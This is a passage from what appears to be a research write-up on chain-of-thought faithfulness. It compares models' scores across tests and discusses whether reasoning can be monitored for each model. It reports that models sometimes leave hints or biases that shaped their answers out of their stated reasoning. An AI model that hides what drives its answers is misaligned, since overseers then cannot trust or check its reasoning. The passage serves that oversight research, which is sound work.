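| Qwen3-32B | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |
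| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.91 ± 0.07 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.92 ± 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.88 ± 0.10 |

Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between these two columns is −0.54. With so few models and such noisy scores, this doesn't establish that the tests disagree, but it gives no reason to use one test's scores to predict the other's.

Tests without planted hints can also change how models rank. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and looked for systematic contradictions, where a model argued for "yes" both times or "no" both times. The contradiction rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, while some other models in commercial use reached 13%. Sonnet did better than R1 on this test,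 but it acknowledged hints less often than R1 in Chen and colleagues' hint test. The percentages from the two tests aren't comparable, because the hint test scores only runs that a hint influenced, whereas a model probably has no bias to leave out of its reasoning on most ordinary question pairs.

Dhoot and colleagues accept that a measurement of how much one model needs to reason does not carry over to another, and conclude that developers have to make the case for monitoring separately for each model. The measurement also may not carry over to a new kind of task for the same model. A researcher can test this by fitting the curves on all but one family of problems, predicting each model's score on the family left out, and then running the models on that family to check the predictions.
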